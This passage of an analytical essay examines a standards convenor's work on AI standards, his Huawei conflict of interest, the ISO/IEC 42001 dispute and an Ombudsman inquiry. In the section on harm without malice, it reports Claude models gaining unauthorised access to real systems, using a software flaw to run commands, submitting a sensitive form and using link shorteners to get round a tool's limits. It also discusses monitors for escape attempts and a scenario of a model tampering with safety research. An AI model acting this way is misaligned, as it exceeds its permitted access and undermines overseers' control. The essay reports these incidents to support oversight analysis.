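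The 2021 chapter, which Filip wrote with Lewis and Harshvardhan Pandit, applies the same approach to the rules themselves. By February 2021 the Council of Europe had counted more than 450 AI initiatives worldwide. Lewis and colleagues feared that competing standards, laws and company policies would undermine trust in AI. They don't measure this risk, but a company that has to follow a standard, a law and its customer's policy needs to know whether their requirements are the same.

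To find out, they use an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them that software can process. They adapted its three basic types from a W3C standard for recording where data comes from. An *activity* is something that happens, an *entity* is something an activity uses or produces, and an *agent* is a person or organisation with some responsibility for it. For example, the activity "address risks and opportunities" uses a list of stakeholders' requirements and produces a risk management plan, and its agent is the organisation as a whole.

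To compare two documents, an analyst lists the activities in each and records which ones form part of others. An activity in one document with no counterpart in the other shows a possible gap. The method was tried on SC 42's own drafts, starting from ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. The common structure that ISO prescribes for management standards yielded 17 activities and 21 entities. These were then matched with the stages of an AI system's life in another draft and with the roles in SC 42's big data standard.

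The drafts were broadly consistent with the management standard, but each covered different parts of it. For example, every main stage in an AI system's life except retirement was linked to the activity on risk, while other management activities had few links or none. The authors accept that uneven coverage may suit the individual projects. The trial was easy because all the drafts came from one committee, whose members were already trying to keep them consistent. The authors left the harder task of comparing standards with laws for later work.

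One objection is that the ontology is only a taxonomy. It can show that two documents both require monitoring, but one may mean an annual review and the other a program that blocks dangerous actions within seconds. The authors wanted a small vocabulary that many people could use, which is reasonable for finding gaps and duplication, but a company could match every activity in it and still have a dangerous system.

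### Can AI do serious harm without malice?

In his 2019 remarks, Filip contrasted a malicious machine with a decision that nobody checks. He left out an important third case, in which a capable system has no ill will but pursues the wrong goal, or pursues the right goal by means its makers would have forbidden. The courier system is a mild example, since it harms the residents only because nobody included them in its instructions. A more capable system with more tools could do much more damage in the same way. It might also find a way around a human check that kept it from its goal, so Filip's remedy could fail when it was most needed.

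Filip's remarks were about popular fears and don't rule out severe accidents. TR 24028 lists "improper specification" among the sources of risk and has clauses on unpredictability and controllability. The 2021 chapter goes further, citing the legal scholar Matthew Scherer to warn that highly automated systems may behave in unforeseeable ways and escape the control of the people responsible for them. But the chapter mentions this only in a list of obstacles to regulation and does not develop it.

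There is now some evidence from real systems, although it comes mainly from a developer's investigations of its own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, and nothing in the models' behaviour looks like malice.

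The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) were milder. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and accessed data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

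These incidents support Filip's main concern, because the models acted without a human check and at least one case went unnoticed for months. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it only in August, while collecting records to share with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models. Claude also might not have sent the sensitive form in the October report if a person had had to approve it first.

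But Filip's explanation, a lack of transparency, doesn't account well for the late discovery. Anthropic had transcripts of what the models did but had trouble finding the few that mattered. Its later search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Anthropic used Claude to review. No team of people could have read them all, so even a fully transparent system can go unchecked if it does enough work.

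The incidents also don't fit his picture of a human checking a system's decision. That works for a diagnosis, which a doctor can review before treating the patient. But an AI agent may take hundreds of small steps in one task, and any of them could be harmful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for attempts by a model to break out of a test environment. It blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a human, so the first check is automatic.

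His emphasis on the mundane risk over the doomsday scenario is harder to judge. The 2026 incidents were closer to the mundane risk, and none was a catastrophe, but small incidents are weak evidence of what a more capable system might do. In a 2026 risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic considers whether a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. One of its examples is a model altering the results of AI safety research, which could make later and more serious harm more likely. Anthropic does not report having seen this happen, but the scenario shows that a leading developer takes the risk of harmful autonomous action seriously. People who worry about that risk are not afraid of AI "for the wrong reasons", even if they are wrong about how likely it is.

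## Does his job at Huawei bear on his role in AI standards?

Filip's job creates a conflict of interest, because Huawei, a Chinese technology company, has a stake in the standards his working group writes. But the main published criticism of company influence on AI standards does not name him or describe anything he did.

He joined Huawei in January 2021 as its strategist for JTC 1, the ISO and IEC committee that oversees SC 42. CPDP's undated speaker page gives his later title as Senior Director of Standards and Industry Development. The XLIFF 2.2 specification still listed him at Huawei in March 2025, but his post in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

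Filip had convened WG 3 for more than two years when Huawei hired him, so the company did not put him in charge of it. SC 42 has reappointed him twice since. Still, his first job title suggests that Huawei wanted him for his knowledge of JTC 1 and his standing there. In 2020, the year before he joined Huawei, he co-wrote a paper noting that a few multinationals dominated AI development.

### How a company's employee can speak for a country

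A company with branches in several EU countries can join the national body in each of them, pay the fees and ask for a place in the delegation, even if its headquarters are elsewhere. Camille Dornier, who followed AI standards for the European consumer organisation BEUC, explains this in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 study by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. A Huawei employee can therefore represent Ireland on the same terms as someone from an Irish firm.

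What he may do there depends on his role. According to the study, experts in a working group speak for themselves and their companies, while a head of delegation must keep to the agreed national position. The study adds that heads of delegation still have influence, partly because they tend to be active in the national committee and others listen to them.

A convenor has more discretion, because consensus does not require unanimity and someone has to decide whether an objection is serious enough to hold up a text. The experts who support the text may come from many countries but all work for one company. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of meetings where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". A convenor who works for the same company would have a reason not to investigate such a connection.

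National bodies can still reject what a working group sends them. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge) describes how the EU strengthened their position in 2022. Only their representatives may now take decisions on standards that the European Commission has requested. The Commission had worried that some multinationals held too many votes, especially in ETSI, the European telecommunications standards organisation. However, the rule does not limit how many company employees sit on the national committees. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) says that corporate experts made up 56% of the AI committee in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. The study has no such figure for Ireland.

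### Who led the Irish delegation to JTC 21?

CPDP's page lists Filip as head of the Irish delegation to JTC 21, the European committee writing standards for the EU AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory says that a Microsoft national standards officer headed the delegation.

Filip most likely held the post first. JTC 21 dates from June 2021, five months after he joined Huawei, and the study describes the position in January 2025. Conference biographies often stay online unchanged for years. But neither source gives a date for a handover, and the study says only that Microsoft staff "regularly" headed the delegation, so Filip and Microsoft staff may have alternated. The study is the better evidence for January 2025 because it is dated. Either way, an employee of a large foreign technology company led the delegation.

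### What the study found

CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards organisations that run JTC 21, do not publish a list of the committee's members. So Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added a few it found in posts and conference biographies, and interviewed more than ten people active in the work.

The study identified 143 people. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Four worked for Huawei, as many as for Microsoft or IBM, and two others had recently left Huawei for other organisations. The study doesn't name the four, so it isn't clear whether Filip is one of them.

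According to the study, this is not a full membership list, but there is no reason to think that some groups advertise their membership more than others. That is doubtful for consultants, who may win clients by mentioning their membership. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission put the membership at more than 200 and agreed that industry was in the majority, calling this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

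A year later the Commission gave a different count, citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. The two counts may differ partly because someone classed as "independent" in one could be classed as a consultant in the other. Headcounts are also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that at most five people write the standards.

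The evidence is thinner for SC 42, where Filip's own group sits. The study says that large technology companies dominate there almost completely, but it bases this on interviews and a 2004 survey of ISO as a whole. It is more specific about the leadership, reporting that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42 and that the working-group convenors included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA. Filip was one such convenor, so Huawei employees were running both WG 3 and the committee that acts on its recommendations, although national bodies cast the votes there.

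The study also says that convenors have "significant power". That is plausible, but it gives no example of a convenor misusing it.

Outsiders have less chance to observe standards work at the international level. EU law gives four organisations, representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests, a right to take part in CEN and CENELEC committees. Hennessy and Mügge point out that these organisations have no such right at ISO and IEC, where some committees have refused three of the four.

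### Why the wording matters for the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight, among other things, but it leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write them. Once the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. Most providers will assess their own systems, so a vague standard would leave them to decide what they have to do.

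A harmonised standard therefore needs requirements that someone can check. An auditor can check whether a company has met "The provider shall measure the error rate for each age group and publish the results", but "The provider should consider testing for bias" is advice that nobody can fail. The Commission's review criteria call for clear wording, reproducible tests and requirements on the product itself rather than on the company's competence.

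Many ISO and IEC texts do not meet that standard. An anonymous member of both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry lobbying was the reason, since requirements "cost industry a lot of money". A more innocent explanation is that it is hard to get countries to agree on values.

In his October 2024 report, Filip called for verifiable requirements and linked them to the agreements under which European bodies can adopt ISO and IEC standards. Such requirements are the opposite of what large companies want, according to the study, but his call for them doesn't prove his independence from Huawei. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. An ISO standard strict enough for the EU to adopt would suit European regulators and also spare Huawei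 a second set of rules.

The committees' work already overlaps considerably. According to Hennessy and Mügge, SC 42 had published or was developing 82 standards by November 2025, and about 20 of them were also in the European work plan as contributions to harmonised standards.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The sharpest disagreement was over ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Article 17 of the AI Act requires a quality management system, and some members of JTC 21 wanted to use 42001 to meet that requirement. The anonymous member of both committees attributed the push to the United States and large technology companies. A Microsoft employee had edited 42001 at SC 42 and was also the editor for this item at JTC 21.

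Critics objected that 42001 deals with an organisation's processes, while the AI Act regulates products. They also objected to its idea of risk. If a bank's credit-scoring system wrongly rejects applicants from one neighbourhood, the risk under the AI Act is the harm to those applicants. Under 42001, the bank looks at the risk to itself, such as a fine or lost customers, and could weigh it against the profit from a cheaper system. That risk is small if few applicants complain, even though the applicants are harmed just as much.

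JTC 21 eventually decided to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from the rest. According to the study, the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission sided with the critics and ruled 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. It also tried to prevent similar disputes. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias*, report that the Commission's January 2025 draft of a revised request set clearer limits on borrowing definitions from ISO.

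WG 3 did not publish 42001, so the dispute is not evidence about Filip's conduct. But according to the study, ISO and IEC standards are generally expected to use the same definition of risk, so the dispute is probably a problem for WG 3's guidance on risk management too.

### The replies and the Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' employers, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September.

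The European Commission replied in February 2026 that seven of its officials were following JTC 21 as observers. It said that about a dozen had reviewed all the draft standards a year earlier and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the requirements. It also said that it would review the final texts itself, and that member states and the European Parliament could object even after citation. It pointed out that a small-business organisation convened the working group on risk and quality management.

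The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and the committee would lose expertise it needs. This is a good argument against banning company employees but not against naming their employers, which would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

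In a reply attached to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC cited their rule that working documents should stay within the bodies doing the work. They stressed that every draft goes out for public comment, and that for AI they had set up a website and supported a newsletter. Public comment lets outsiders object to a finished draft, but it doesn't show them who proposed the wording.

Anjinho was not fully satisfied. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards. The Commission had argued that this did not apply to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, because drafts have no legal effect. In the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the court had not decided this question.

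Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of their work was meaningful, but she encouraged it to press them for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. Her decision concerns the Commission's oversight in Europe, so it neither clears nor criticises anyone at ISO or IEC.

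The standards are late. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act. Work seems to have been continuing in November, when the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) still referred to the organisations "tasked with developing" them. According to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation, so the rules may also change.

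The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a larger change proposed by Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw, two experts involved in the European work. They would leave standards for interoperability and basic safety to the existing bodies, but have the Commission preside over drafting where a product affects many people whose interests conflict with its maker's. By that test, an industry committee could keep a format like XLIFF, while subjects such as bias and human oversight would move to a more public process.

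### What would count as evidence against him

Filip has a conflict of interest whenever he judges consensus on a text that could affect Huawei's products, even if he judges it fairly. Misconduct would mean using his position to get Huawei a result the group had not agreed to. Neither Corporate Europe Observatory's study nor Filip's October 2024 report contains an example of that.

This is only weak evidence in his favour, because most of the relevant records are confidential. Filip's report doesn't show who proposed which wording or who employs the experts. WG 3's minutes could show whether he declared consensus despite objections to text that Huawei wanted. The comments on each draft and the group's decisions on them could show whether Huawei's proposals succeeded more often than similar ones from others. The Irish mirror committee's records could show whether he presented the positions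 it had agreed on.

Even someone with access to the comments would need to know the experts' employers. The Commission says JTC 21's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. WG 3 could reduce the problem by recording employers in its minutes and letting someone other than Filip judge consensus when a Huawei proposal is in dispute. Filip's report doesn't mention any such arrangement.
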